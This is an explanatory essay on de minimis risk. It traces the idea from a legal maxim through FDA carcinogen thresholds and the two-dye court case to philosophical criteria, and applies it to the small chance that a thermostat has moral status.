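# Treating a tiny probability of moral status as de minimis: what the concept means and when it applies

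## Ignoring a small risk, and what it would mean for a device to matter

A household thermostat measures a room's temperature and turns on the heating when it falls below a set level. Few people think that the thermostat feels anything, but it would be hard to prove that it does not, because scientists do not agree on why any physical system, including the human brain, has experiences. There remains a possibility, presumably very small, that the thermostat can be harmed in a way that matters for its own sake. The question is whether someone who turns it down, unplugs it or throws it away is justified in ignoring that possibility.

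Philosophers and risk analysts call a nonzero risk *de minimis* when it is so small that a decision-maker may legitimately ignore it. The phrase comes from a legal maxim about trifles, and regulators later applied it to chemicals and other hazards. The entry *risk de minimis* in the glossary of IUPAC, the international chemists' union, gives the usual level as a probability below one in a hundred thousand or one in a million, and says the term can also mean "virtually safe".

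People routinely ignore small risks. In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Smith (2022) describes finding an ingredient missing while he cooks and wondering whether to drive to the shops. He considers the time, the effort and whether the shops are open, but not the chance of causing a fatal accident on the way. He knows that such an accident could happen, but takes the risk to be too small to factor in. The driver's uncertainty is about whether he will hit a pedestrian, since he knows that pedestrians can die. A householder deciding whether to unplug the thermostat is instead unsure whether there is anyone there to harm, even though he knows exactly what unplugging it will do to the device.

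### What it would take for a thermostat to matter

An entity has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. *The Grounds of Moral Status*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of an animal, which has moral status if there is at least some moral reason to avoid its suffering for the animal's own sake, whatever the consequences for anyone else. Smashing a thermostat may wrong the landlord who owns it. It may also coarsen the person who smashes it, as Kant thought cruelty to animals would. These are reasons to leave the thermostat alone, but they don't give it moral status because they concern people rather than the thermostat itself.

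In *Sentience and Moral Status*, the philosopher David Chalmers reports a standard view that humans and dogs have moral status and cups do not. He distinguishes full moral status, which ordinary humans have, from partial moral status, which belongs to anything that matters for its own sake at all. The thermostat would need only partial status to matter morally.

Phenomenal consciousness means having experiences, so that there is something it is like to be the thing in question. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, a report on whether AI systems could have interests of their own, Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) illustrate it with the reader's own experience of how the words on the screen look, how music in the room sounds and how the couch feels. To ask whether a thermostat is conscious when it registers seventeen degrees is to ask whether it has any experience as it does so, the way a person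 feels cold.

Sentience is the narrower capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. This quality of feeling good or bad is called valence. Sitting on a comfortable couch has positive valence, a toothache has negative valence, and seeing a grey wall seems to have little or none. Chalmers warns that writers also use "sentience" for consciousness in general, and sometimes for mere responsiveness to stimuli, with or without experience. A thermostat is trivially sentient in this last sense, but that doesn't imply that it has feelings.

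In decision theory, a credence is a degree of belief, written as a number between 0 and 1. Someone about to toss a fair coin has a credence of 0.5 that it will land heads. In *Against the De Minimis Principle*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) compare this coin with one that a person knows only to have either two heads or two tails. The credence in heads is again 0.5, though the person has far less to base it on. A credence about whether the thermostat has experiences resembles the credence about the second coin. The thermostat either has experiences or does not, so a credence of one in a million measures how strongly someone believes that it does, not how often thermostats have experiences.

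The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a household skips an £80 boiler service and takes on a one-in-a-hundred chance of a £600 repair. It saves £80 for certain, and the expected cost of the repair is £6, so the expected value of skipping the service is £74.

### Consciousness, sentience or agency

Philosophers disagree about which property gives a thing moral status. Bentham and Peter Singer tied it to sentience, the capacity to suffer or enjoy, and many others agree that sentience is enough. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) gives the simple argument that suffering goes against the interests of whatever can suffer, and that people have a duty to any such creature to relieve its pain if they can. Philosophers disagree more about whether consciousness is enough even without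 valence.

Chalmers tentatively defends this view and is much surer that valence is not required. He imagines "philosophical Vulcans", beings who see, think and pursue projects but never feel pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering, and judges that it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour's drive. Long and colleagues object that many of the beings in such thought experiments have goals as well as experiences, and the goals may be why they seem to matter. A subject that passively experienced a colour, with no pleasure or desire, is a harder case. If a thermostat had experiences, it would presumably be closer to that passive subject than to a Vulcan.

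On other views, agency is enough for moral status, with or without consciousness. In the broadest sense, an agent is anything that senses its environment and responds, and Long and colleagues note that this includes thermostats. They allow that some people might consider even this enough for moral status, but they set that view aside and focus on more demanding kinds of agency, beginning with the capacity to set and pursue goals using beliefs, desires and intentions. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026), which offers a formal test for agency, concludes that minimal agency does not necessarily confer moral status.

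The demanding versions have supporters. *Artificial Persons* (2026) lists recent authors who doubt that sentience is primary, including Ladak, who holds that sufficiently complex preferences and goals may be enough. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes theories that base moral status on the potential to perfect one's own capacities, and others that require only access consciousness. Roughly, a state is access conscious when it is available for the direct control of thought and action.

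The thermostat raises the same problem on each of these views, but the source of doubt differs. If moral status depends on consciousness, the doubt is whether the device has experiences. If it depends on sentience, those experiences must also feel good or bad, so the probability of moral status can only be the same or lower. On the agency views, we need not have any doubt about the device itself, because an engineer can describe everything it does. The remaining doubt is about ethics, namely whether such minimal agency could be enough for moral status.

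Someone who is unsure which view is right has to combine them, so confidence that a device feels nothing does not by itself make the probability that it has moral status tiny. Suppose, for illustration, that a person is certain that thermostats feel nothing but has a credence of 0.01 that sensing and responding suffice for moral status. That person is committed to a credence of at least 0.01 that a thermostat has moral status.

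### Two senses of "risk"

Writers on de minimis risk use "risk" in different senses. Two of the technical uses listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) matter here. The first is the probability of an unwanted event, as when someone puts the risk that smoking will shorten a smoker's life at about 50 per cent. The second is that probability multiplied by a measure of the event's severity. If severity is measured by the number of people killed, the risk of an accident is the expected number of deaths.

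Lundgren and Stefánsson define risk in the second way, as probability times severity. They report that the philosopher Martin Peterson uses the word for the probability alone, and that on his account a risk is de minimis when its probability falls below some threshold, however bad the outcome. For Fiksel, an earlier writer on risk regulation, the expected value must fall below the threshold.

When the stakes are high, it matters a lot whether the threshold applies to probability alone or to expected harm, which is probability multiplied by severity. Suppose a stubbed toe and an explosion that kills five million people each have a probability of one in a million. A probability threshold of one in a hundred thousand would let a decision-maker ignore both. But the explosion's expected harm is five deaths and the stubbed toe's is almost nothing, so a threshold on expected harm could let the decision-maker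 ignore the toe but not the explosion.

For the thermostat, probability times severity is also much harder to work out than probability alone. Besides the chance that unplugging the device harms something with moral status, a householder must estimate how bad being unplugged would be for a thermostat, if it could be bad at all. That is hard to estimate because nobody knows what such a device would want or mind.

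In *Moral Consideration for AI Systems by 2030*, Sebo and Long separate the chance that a being has moral status from the chance that a given action harms it if it does. If each is one in forty, the chance that the action harms a being with moral status is one in sixteen hundred. That is below the one-in-a-thousand threshold they adopt for the sake of argument, so this action's effect might be ignorable. But the chance that the being has moral status is still well above the threshold, so someone dealing with it would have to assess other actions separately.

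### Disbelieving, ignoring, accepting and discounting

Four people might unplug the same thermostat without hesitation but have different attitudes to the possibility that it matters morally. Only one of them would be treating the risk as de minimis.

One person is convinced that a device cannot matter for its own sake. Perhaps she has no doubt that only living organisms can have experiences and that nothing without experiences can matter in this way. Her credence that the device matters is zero, so she has no small risk to ignore, and an expected-value calculation would give the harm no weight however terrible it was. Smith's cook does not think the car accident is impossible, and few people who had thought about theories of consciousness would be justified in being certain that the thermostat doesn't matter.

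Another householder grants that the possibility is real and removes it from the decision before he starts to deliberate. This is de minimis treatment. Mumpower (1986), in *An Analysis of the de minimis Strategy for Risk Management*, describes a strategy under which risks below a specified level count as trivial and are exempt from further consideration, so as to avoid wasteful concern with them. (Some versions of the principle are milder and prescribe only a different handling of such risks.)

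Smith explains how to add this removal to standard expected utility theory. The decision-maker lists the possible outcomes of an action, removes every outcome whose probability is below the threshold, raises the probabilities of the remaining outcomes so that they again sum to 1, and calculates the expected value from those. Suppose that replacing the old thermostat has a one-in-a-billion chance of harming a being with moral status and otherwise just saves £30 a year. With a threshold of one in a million, the harm is removed, the saving is treated as certain, and the householder considers only the money. This would be true however severe the harm was, because outcomes are removed based only on their probability.

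Ignoring a risk in this way differs from never having noticed it, because someone must first have judged the probability to be low. Sebo and Long say of neglected risks in general that even where people may disregard an effect on others, they first have to ask whether the risk is negligible. Most thermostat owners have never asked this about their thermostats. Confidence in the answer may matter too. Lundgren and Stefánsson mention the view that a cautious decision-maker should be more careful the less confidence she has in her estimate of a probability, which could mean a lower threshold, or none at all, for poorly grounded estimates. Any estimate of the probability that a thermostat has moral status is very poorly grounded.

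A third householder weighs the possible harm against the cost of keeping an obsolete device running and decides to go ahead. She has accepted the risk. Lundgren and Stefánsson illustrate acceptance with a medicine. A patient may take a drug with a very high risk of side effects because the expected benefit is great enough, and nobody would call that risk de minimis. The patient considered the risk and judged that the benefit outweighed it. The patient could be said to ignore the side effects once the choice is made, but a de minimis principle excludes a risk before the weighing starts, even from the preliminary risk analysis.

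The last householder gives the possibility a small weight. In Sebo and Long's example, a being has a 10 per cent chance of moral status, so its interests count, other things equal, for 10 per cent of what they would if its status were certain. On what they call the no threshold view, even a one-in-a-quintillion chance gets proportionate weight. Chalmers reasons similarly about "zombies", imagined beings that resemble humans but lack consciousness. He is inclined to think that they do not matter, but holds that a one-in-a-thousand chance that each matters as much as a conscious chicken would make it reasonable to save a thousand zombies rather than one chicken. Standard expected utility theory treats every risk this way and, as Smith observes, has no way to ignore an outcome with any probability above zero.

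With a single thermostat, discounting the risk and ignoring it will nearly always lead to the same conduct, so people easily confuse the two. They differ in practice when a precaution has no downside. Sebo and Long, following the philosopher Bradley Monton, consider the risk of stubbing a toe on a couch. If avoiding it means a detour, the slight chance of a slight pain may not justify the extra steps. If another path is equally direct, only a person who gives the risk some weight has a reason to take that path. The same would hold for a householder choosing between two equally convenient ways of disposing of an old thermostat, one of them gentler on the device if it could feel.

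## From legal maxim to the virtually safe dose

"De minimis" is short for *de minimis non curat lex*, a maxim that American judges translate as "the law does not concern itself with trifles". Whipple explains in *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* that lawyers use the phrase for matters too trivial to deserve a court's time. His example is a police officer who decides not to cite a driver for going one mile per hour over the speed limit.

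That driver certainly broke the law, but the officer overlooks the offence because it is so slight. When regulators borrowed the phrase for chemicals and radiation, they proposed to overlook a very small probability of a serious harm, such as death from cancer, rather than a harm that was itself slight. Menkes and Frey (1987), in *De Minimis Risk as a Regulatory Tool*, trace the proposal to a shortage of resources, since agencies could not manage the seemingly unlimited number of risks they faced. The problem was especially awkward for carcinogens in the United States, where Congress had passed laws that allowed no risk of cancer from certain substances, while chemists were getting much better at detecting traces of them.

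### Zero risk and better chemistry

Toxicologists in the 1950s assumed that most chemicals did no harm below some dose. *Why De Minimis?* (Adler 2007) describes the method that follows from this assumption. Toxicologists find the highest dose at which test animals show no ill effect and divide it, typically by 100, to allow for differences between animals and people and among people.

Officials did not trust this method with carcinogens. Rodricks (2019), a former scientist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), recounts in the memoir *When Risk Assessment Came to Washington* that the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare presented Congress with a statement from the National Cancer Institute. According to the statement, no one could tell how much or how little of a carcinogen would give a person cancer. Congress then adopted the Delaney Clause in 1958, which forbids regulators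 to treat a food additive as safe if it causes cancer in people or animals that eat it. A similar clause for colour additives followed in 1960. Fiksel (1987), in *De Minimis Risk*, complains that statutes on environmental and technological risks often contain absolute statements that nobody can realistically satisfy.

More sensitive chemical tests made such statements harder to accept. Merrill notes that chemists could detect no less than 50 parts per million of a material in 1958, but could detect parts per trillion twenty years later. A food that passed as free of a chemical in 1958 could therefore fail in 1978 with the same amount in it.

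Rodricks saw this happen with aflatoxin, a potent carcinogen that a mould produces in peanuts and other crops. The FDA set its limit at the lowest level chemists could then detect, 30 micrograms per kilogram, and lowered it to 20 as methods improved. By 1972 chemists could detect 2 micrograms, and if the FDA had kept lowering the limit to match, it would have had to condemn very large fractions of some crops.

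Drugs for farm animals raised the same difficulty. In the 1960s Congress allowed farmers to use carcinogenic drugs as long as inspectors could find "no residue" in the meat, milk or eggs. But every test has a detection limit, so "no residue" only meant that any residue was below that limit. Nobody who applied the rule had estimated the risk, although the rule seemed to require zero risk. Rodricks points out that meat could legally contain more of a strong carcinogen than of a weak one because the strong one was harder to detect.

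### How Mantel and Bryan calculated a virtually safe dose

Mantel and Bryan, two National Cancer Institute researchers, had already proposed a way to estimate a virtually safe dose in *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents* (1961). They argued that experiments can never demonstrate absolute safety and can only put an upper limit on a risk, so they proposed choosing a tiny level of risk in advance and working out the dose that corresponds to it. They suggested that a risk of 1 in 100 million was low enough to count as "virtual safety", but acknowledged that the number was arbitrary and that others might be used as conditions required.

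Mantel and Bryan begin with an animal test. Suppose 100 mice receive a dose of some chemical and none develops a tumour. The true risk at that dose may still be well above zero, because the mice may have been lucky. If each mouse has a probability P of developing a tumour, the chance that none of the 100 does is (1 − P)¹⁰⁰. Mantel and Bryan look for the value of P that makes this chance 1 per cent, which they count as very unlikely. Solving (1 − P)¹⁰⁰ = 0.01 gives P = 0.045. So the test shows only that the risk is below 4.5 per cent, with what they call 99 per cent assurance.

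Testing more mice would lower this figure, but showing directly that the risk is below 1 in 100 million would take some 460 million mice without a single tumour. Mantel and Bryan add that in a group that large, a few animals would almost certainly develop something unusual by chance, and nobody could rule out the chemical as the cause.

They therefore have to assume how quickly risk falls as the dose falls. They express each risk as a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution, so a risk of 4.5 per cent is 1.695 standard deviations below the mean and a risk of 1 in 100 million is 5.612 below it. They then assume that every tenfold cut in the dose moves the risk down by one standard deviation. The gap between the two risks is 3.917 standard deviations, so the dose has to fall by a factor of 10 to the power 3.917, or about 8,300. The virtually safe dose is about 1/8,300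 of the dose that the mice received.

The size of the test group makes a large difference to the answer, as their results for groups without tumours show.

| Mice tested, none with tumours | Highest risk consistent with the result | Virtually safe dose, as a fraction of the dose tested |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 1/190,000 |
| 50 | 8.8% | 1/18,000 |
| 100 | 4.5% | 1/8,300 |
| 500 | 0.92% | 1/1,800 |
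| 1,000 | 0.46% | 1/1,000 |

A manufacturer with little evidence gets a very low dose limit, and can raise that limit by testing more animals. The method also works when tumours appear. If 10 of 100 mice develop them, the upper limit on the risk is about 19 per cent and the virtually safe dose is 1/55,000 of the dose tested.

Mantel and Bryan applied the method to data on methylcholanthrene, a powerful carcinogen that earlier researchers had injected into mice at twelve doses. No tumours occurred at the four lowest doses. The method still gave a virtually safe dose of 0.00000009 milligrams per mouse, roughly 1/11,000 of the second-lowest dose tested. They conceded that this would in practice rule out any use in which people might swallow the chemical, but thought that reasonable for so potent a carcinogen.

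### How the answer depends on the curve

The result depends mostly on the assumption about how risk falls with dose, which nobody can check at the low doses where it matters. With ordinary poisons, a tenfold change in dose typically moves the response by 10 to 50 standard deviations or more. With antibiotics the figure is about 3, and in some work with viruses about 2. Mantel and Bryan tried to be cautious by assuming only 1, which makes risk fall more slowly and so requires a larger cut in dose to reach the chosen risk level. Their estimate errs on the safe side if the true curve is, on average, at least that steep down to the estimated dose.

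On the "one-hit" model, a single particle of a substance is enough to cause the harm, and at low doses the risk is proportional to the dose. Suppose that 1 milligram of a chemical gives tumours to 1 per cent of animals, and a regulator wants the dose that would affect only 1 in 100 million. Mantel and Bryan calculate that this dose is about 0.0005 milligrams on their own curve. On the one-hit curve it is a millionth of a milligram, which is 500 times lower. If the harm takes two separate hits, each with a probability proportional to the dose, cutting the dose to a thousandth cuts the risk to a millionth, so 0.001 milligrams is low enough. Mantel and Bryan warn that nobody should use their procedure if there is any suspicion that the one-hit curve applies.

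Experiments could not settle which curve was right. According to Rodricks, the models statisticians proposed in the 1970s fitted the animal data about equally well but gave very different risks at the far lower doses people receive. Some critics concluded that the estimates were useless. Rodricks accepted most of their criticisms but thought that regulators would protect people less well if they ignored risk. The FDA eventually chose a straight-line model, in which any dose carries a risk proportional to its size, because several publications had shown that Mantel and Bryan's curve did not reliably give an upper limit on risk.

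### One in a million

The FDA also changed the level of risk. *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings, 1973 → 1977 → 1979* excerpts the agency's notices on the "no residue" rule for drugs such as diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that farmers gave cattle to promote growth. In 1973 the agency proposed Mantel and Bryan's level of 1 in 100 million and, like them, called it arbitrary but conservative. The final rule of 1977 set the level at 1 in a million over a lifetime.

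In a 1979 notice, the FDA explained that the original figure had been too restrictive and had brought little benefit to public health. It wanted the highest level that would not significantly increase people's risk of cancer, so that useful drugs and additives could stay on the market. Outside suggestions had ranged from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100 million. The agency admitted that it was difficult to choose between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and said it had taken the more cautious number. Rodricks credits the change to Peter Barton Hutt, the agency's general counsel, and describes it as a policy choice rather than a scientific one. Kelly (1991), in *The Myth of 10⁻⁶ as a Definition of Acceptable Risk*, goes further and calls the use of the number arbitrary.

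The effect of a hundredfold increase in the permitted risk depends on the curve. In the example of 100 mice without tumours, a risk of 1 in a million on Mantel and Bryan's curve corresponds to about 1/1,100 of the tested dose, roughly seven times the dose for 1 in 100 million. On a straight line from the same 4.5 per cent, it corresponds to only 1/45,000. The FDA's looser limit, combined with its straight-line model, would therefore permit less of the chemical than Mantel and Bryan's stricter limit did with their curve.

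Other agencies adopted similar figures. Adler reports that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not require the clean-up of an inactive waste site if the added lifetime cancer risk was below 1 in a million. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA must consider tightening its standards for a carcinogenic pollutant if the risk exceeds that same figure. But the threshold was never uniform. The workplace safety agency, OSHA, left a carcinogen unregulated only if a worker's lifetime risk was substantially below 1 in 1,000, and the National Academies describe an EPA policy that might accept 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person while aiming for 1 in a million for most people.

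A one-in-a-million risk can still cause many deaths in a large country. Whipple imagines an annual risk of death of 1 in a million. Among 1,000 people, it would cause one death every thousand years on average, but among the 230 million people then living in the United States, it would cause 230 a year. The FDA's figure covers a whole lifetime, so the same population would expect 230 cancers over about 70 years, or a little over three a year. That estimate may be too high, because it assumes that everyone bears the full risk, and agencies often calculate the risk for people with unusually high exposure. Whipple argues that a threshold on each person's risk treats both populations alike, although most of us would spend far more to prevent 230 deaths than a thousandth of one.

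### The case of the two dyes

In 1986 the FDA tried to apply the idea directly to the Delaney Clause for colour additives. It approved two dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, for externally applied cosmetics, although it had found that both caused cancer in laboratory animals. A panel of government scientists had estimated the lifetime cancer risk to users at no more than 1 in 19 billion for the orange dye and 1 in 9 million for the red. The agency described these risks as "so trivial as to be effectively no risk" and claimed inherent authority to make a de minimis exception for any lifetime risk below 1 in a million. Public Citizen, a consumer group, challenged the decision in court.

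The D.C. Circuit's *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987) went against the FDA, even though the judges agreed that the risks were trivial. They compared them with other risks of 1 in a million over a lifetime, such as eating one peanut with the permitted level of aflatoxin every 250 days, or spending 17 hours a year in Denver, where cosmic radiation is stronger than in Washington. The red dye carried about a ninth of that risk. (If all 230 million Americans had borne it in full, the expected toll would still have been about 26 cancers over their lifetimes. For the orange dye it would have been about a hundredth of one case.)

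Under American administrative law, the court explained, an agency can usually make an exception when regulation would achieve little or nothing, unless Congress has been "extraordinarily rigid". It cannot do so merely because the costs exceed the benefits. This matches the difference between ignoring a risk and accepting it after weighing it against something else. The judges found that Congress had been that rigid. The law let the FDA consider many factors for every other kind of hazard, but said that a dye that causes cancer in people or animals "shall be deemed unsafe". In 1960 a House committee had also rejected scientists' requests to allow minute amounts of carcinogens.

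The court reached this conclusion "with some reluctance", because a strict reading could make people less safe. A manufacturer barred from using a carcinogenic dye with a risk of 1 in 20 million might switch to a dye that is poisonous in some other way, with a risk of 1 in 10 million. But the judges could see why Congress might have wanted an absolute rule. People were frightened of cancer, several members of Congress thought a few shades of lipstick were easy to do without, and Congress could change the law if the rule worked badly.

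The judges were interpreting a statute, so their ruling does not show that it is wrong to ignore a risk of 1 in 19 billion. They thought these dyes would have been a good case for a de minimis exception if the law had allowed one. They were less persuaded that ignoring small risks saves an agency effort. The FDA could call the dyes' risks trivial only after elaborate animal tests and a further assessment of the risk to people, so the exception had given the agency extra work. It would also take work to show, rather than just assume, that a thermostat's chance of having moral status is below some threshold.

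### Current practice and the thermostat

As of August 2026, the FDA still uses a threshold of 1 in a million for carcinogenic drugs given to farm animals. Under the eCFR's *Regulation of Carcinogenic Compounds Used in Food-Producing Animals* (1987), the agency uses animal tests to calculate the concentration of residue that corresponds to a maximum lifetime cancer risk of 1 in a million in the test animals. It assumes that this concentration does not significantly increase the cancer risk to people who eat the food. The company must then supply a method sensitive enough to detect that concentration, and the FDA is satisfied only when the method detects no residue.

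The requirement of zero residue has therefore survived alongside the risk calculation, with "no residue" now defined as less than the approved method can detect. The Department of Justice (1995) had advised that the FDA may not declare "no residue" when a method detects a carcinogenic residue, even if the amount is too small to pose a significant risk. The 1-in-a-million figure therefore determines how sensitive the method must be, but doesn't allow the FDA to disregard a residue the method detects.

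All of this depends on a measured hazard, a dose, and a model that links the two. Nobody has measured such a hazard for the thermostat. A hundred mice without tumours are evidence because a pathologist would have seen any tumours. Unplugging a hundred thermostats and seeing no sign of distress tells us very little, because nobody knows what distress in a thermostat would look like, or whether it would show at all. Unplugging a thousand wouldn't help, because thermostats of the same design presumably either all have experiences or all lack them, whereas each mouse is a separate trial.

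It is also unclear what the dose would be. Counting thermostats and how often people unplug them gives a rough equivalent of exposure. But extrapolating from beings that plainly suffer down to a thermostat requires some quantity that the thermostat has less of, such as complexity or the amount of information it processes, and a curve showing how the probability of experience falls as that quantity decreases. Toxicologists disagreed about the shape of the curve but agreed that the horizontal axis was the amount of the chemical. Without an agreed theory of consciousness, scientists have no comparable quantity for the thermostat.

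A closer parallel elsewhere in risk regulation is a threshold for degrees of belief, which Adler also counts as a de minimis test. He points out that the figures agencies use for individual risks are frequencies, such as the proportion of similarly exposed people who get cancer. But an analyst who is unsure which dose-response curve is correct could give each one a credence and average over them. Because there are infinitely many possible curves, she has to leave out those she considers very improbable. A householder who ignores the possibility that a thermostat feels anything similarly leaves out a hypothesis about what kinds of thing can have experiences, and he has no probability for it from tests on animals or devices.

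## Ways of drawing the line

Someone who wants to ignore the chance that a thermostat has moral status needs to know how small a chance is small enough. The most familiar answer is one in a million, but there are other ways to draw the line. In 2002 the philosopher Martin Peterson examined three criteria for calling a risk de minimis: a specific number, the impossibility of detecting the harm, and a comparison with natural levels of risk. He rejected all three and suggested a threshold without a sharp edge. Lundgren and Stefánsson review his arguments as part of their case against the whole idea of de minimis risk, and add that any such threshold must vary with context. These writers discuss hazards such as chemicals and radiation, so applying their criteria to a thermostat is an extrapolation.

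### A specific number

On the specific-number view, a risk is de minimis if its probability is below a stated figure, such as one in a million. This view is attractive because two people with the same estimate must reach the same verdict, and a third person can check it. Adler doubts that checking is so easy, because a numerical test requires a risk assessment, which people can often dispute.

Peterson objects that nobody can justify one number over its neighbours, such as ignoring a lifetime risk of one in a million but not a risk that is a thousandth of a per cent higher. The same objection applies to speed limits, and few people think it is a reason to abolish them. The wide range of proposed numbers is more worrying. Philosophers' proposals, which Bradley Monton has catalogued, generally run from one in ten thousand to one in ten quadrillion, so the highest is a trillion times the lowest.

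One way to narrow the range of possible thresholds is to work backwards from cases. If it is reasonable to ignore the chance of killing someone on a short drive to the shops, the threshold must be higher than that chance. It must also be lower than any risk that nobody should ignore. This method only helps people who agree about the cases, and they may well disagree about devices.

A threshold is also useless without a probability to compare with it. Toxicologists get theirs from animal tests, but for the thermostat's moral status we have only a credence. In *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, Carter and Peterson (2014) argue that a low estimate is not enough to make a risk de minimis. Suppose an analyst estimates a one-in-a-billion chance that a substance will give someone cancer, but thinks there is only a 1 per cent chance that this estimate is correct. They say it would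 be ridiculous to call the risk de minimis, because the real probability could be much higher. The analyst also needs a standard for how sure she must be that the risk is below the threshold.

Carter and Peterson see no good way to combine a risk's estimated probability with the analyst's confidence in that estimate. If she multiplies a probability of one in a billion by a confidence of 1 per cent, she gets one in a hundred billion, so the less she trusts her estimate, the smaller the risk appears. If she applies a separate threshold to each, she gets strange results near the thresholds: a risk that barely meets both is de minimis, while a far smaller risk is not if she is very slightly less sure of the estimate.

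The problem with multiplying seems fixable. The product covers only the case where the analyst's estimate is correct, so she has to add the risk from the other case, which she thinks is 99 per cent likely. Suppose she puts the chance of cancer in that case at about 1 in 1,000. The overall probability is then (0.01 × 10⁻⁹) + (0.99 × 10⁻³), or just under 1 in 1,000. Her doubt now raises the estimated risk, as it should, but she may have little idea how likely the harm is if her estimate is wrong.

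That guess can matter more than the estimate itself when the object is a thermostat. Suppose a householder is 99 per cent confident in a theory of consciousness that gives the device a 1 in a billion chance of having experiences. If the theory is wrong, he thinks the chance is 1 in 1,000. His overall credence is then about 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times the theory's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the theory is wrong. He could ignore the thermostat's possible experiences under a threshold of 1 in 10,000, but not under a threshold of 1 in a million.

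Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues that our evidence usually cannot settle the exact probability of a very improbable outcome, and that this is sometimes a good reason to round the probability down to zero. The argument is most convincing when someone is confident that a probability is tiny but cannot say how tiny, and much less convincing when, for all they know, it could be one in a thousand or one in a trillion. Many people who consider whether thermostats have moral status may be in the second position.

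### Harms that nobody could detect

On the non-detectability view, a risk is de minimis if scientists could not establish afterwards whether the harm had happened. The physicist Alvin Weinberg makes a related proposal in *Science and Its Limits*. Scientists would agree on a level of exposure "beyond demonstrable effect", and regulators would set the de minimis level at some fraction of it, perhaps a tenth. For one type of radiation, he puts the first level at 100 millirems a year (a millirem is a unit of radiation dose), so the de minimis level would be 10. He concedes that science cannot show whether a tenth is the right fraction. He also asks whether courts should turn away lawsuits over exposures below a de minimis level, since nobody could prove who was to blame.

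Peterson argues against the view with an example from Hansson's *The Moral Significance of Indetectable Effects* (1999). Three substances each raise a person's probability of dying by half a percentage point, but from different baselines. The table shows the effect on 1,000 exposed people.

| Substance | Risk of death without exposure | Risk of death with exposure | Expected deaths, without and with exposure | What investigators can establish |
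|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | about 0% | 0.5% | about 0, then 5 | Which people the substance killed |
| B | 1% | 1.5% | 10, then 15 | That it killed about 5 of the 15, but not which 5 |
| C | 10% | 10.5% | 100, then 105 | Nothing, because random variation hides the extra deaths |

All three substances kill about five people in every thousand, but only the risk from substance C would be de minimis. That risk is 1 in 200, five thousand times the usual threshold of one in a million, so a harm can be undetectable without being improbable.

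Whether anyone can detect the deaths also depends on how many people are exposed. Among 1,000 people with a 10 per cent risk of death, the number of deaths typically varies by nine or ten from one group to another, so five extra deaths from Substance C would not stand out. Among 100,000 people, the substance would cause 500 extra deaths against a typical variation of about 95, and investigators who knew the normal death rate would notice. Substance C would therefore be de minimis in a village but not in a city, even though every resident would face the same risk.

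The thermostat passes this test, since nobody could establish afterwards that unplugging it had hurt it. A crab would also pass if no experiment could settle whether crabs feel pain, so even someone who thought they more likely than not do would have to treat the risk of hurting one as de minimis. The same applies to any other being whose experiences nobody can verify, which might include other people if the standard of proof is strict enough.

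A defender could relax the standard and accept behaviour and anatomy as evidence. That would protect dogs, but it would still exclude the beings least like us because they are hard to study, even if they were quite likely to have experiences. If neuroscientists later confirmed a theory of consciousness, the thermostat might no longer be ignorable, even though it had not changed, much as foods became illegal when chemists improved their tests.

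### No worse than nature

According to the natural-occurrence view, a risk that people create is de minimis if its probability is no higher than that of the same type of natural risk. Weinberg defends a stricter version, which he developed in 1978 with Howard Adler (not the Adler who wrote *Why De Minimis?*). Living things have always been exposed to cosmic radiation, for example, and have presumably adapted to it. Any harm from this exposure cannot be very great, because humanity has survived. An artificial exposure that is small compared with the natural one should therefore be acceptable, and at the very least nobody could ever measure its effect.

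To decide what counts as small, Howard Adler suggested using the standard deviation of natural background radiation, which is about 20 per cent of the average, or 20 millirems a year. A Swedish researcher, Westermark, suggested 10 per cent of the background level for natural carcinogens such as arsenic. Weinberg admits that any such level is "somewhat arbitrary", but thinks that without one people will argue forever and only lawyers will benefit.

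American nuclear regulators make a similar comparison, but with everyday accidents instead of nature. Adler reports that they aim for reactor accidents to add no more than 0.1 per cent to the average nearby resident's risk of dying promptly in an accident. That is an added risk of at most 1 in 2 million a year.

Some natural risks, however, are too serious to ignore. Peterson's example is radon, a radioactive gas. Other risks have no natural counterpart to serve as a benchmark. Lundgren and Stefánsson add that the view seems to infer what people ought to do from what is the case, and to assume that natural things are good. The argument from survival is also weaker than it looks, because an exposure that killed one person in a thousand, mostly in old age, would kill millions of people while hardly threatening the species.

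Even if we can tell natural risks from artificial ones, people might accept a natural level of risk without being entitled to ignore it. Someone who lives with cosmic radiation because moving would be too much trouble has weighed that risk against something else. So tolerating a background risk does not show that people can leave another risk of the same size out of their decisions.

It is hard to say what the background would be for a thermostat. One candidate is the suffering that already occurs in nature from starvation and predation. Anything a thermostat could undergo would be trivial by comparison, but so would the pain of a kicked dog.

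A rock might be a better baseline. Panpsychists hold that consciousness is a fundamental feature of matter, so anyone who gives their view some credence may think there is a slight chance that even rocks have moral status. If a thermostat is no more likely to have moral status than a rock, someone who ignores rocks can consistently ignore thermostats.

But some theorists think that processing information is enough for consciousness, and on their view a thermostat is more likely to be conscious than a rock. The householder might then apply a threshold to the difference between the thermostat's probability and the rock's. Regulators do something similar when they ask how much a chemical adds to a person's existing risk of cancer, which Adler calls an incremental probability. This approach still assumes that it is right to ignore rocks. Humanity's survival is at least some evidence that background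 radiation does people little harm, but people's long experience of breaking rocks is no evidence about whether rocks are conscious.

### A threshold with no sharp edge

Peterson himself suggests that "de minimis" is a vague term, like "tall" or "bald", with clear cases on both sides and doubtful ones in between. He takes a lifetime risk of one in a trillion to be clearly negligible, and calls risks that are clearly too large to ignore *de manifestis*. He thinks experts cannot agree about one in a million because it is a borderline case. Treating the term as vague also means he does not have to explain why a tiny increase in probability would turn a negligible risk into a serious one.

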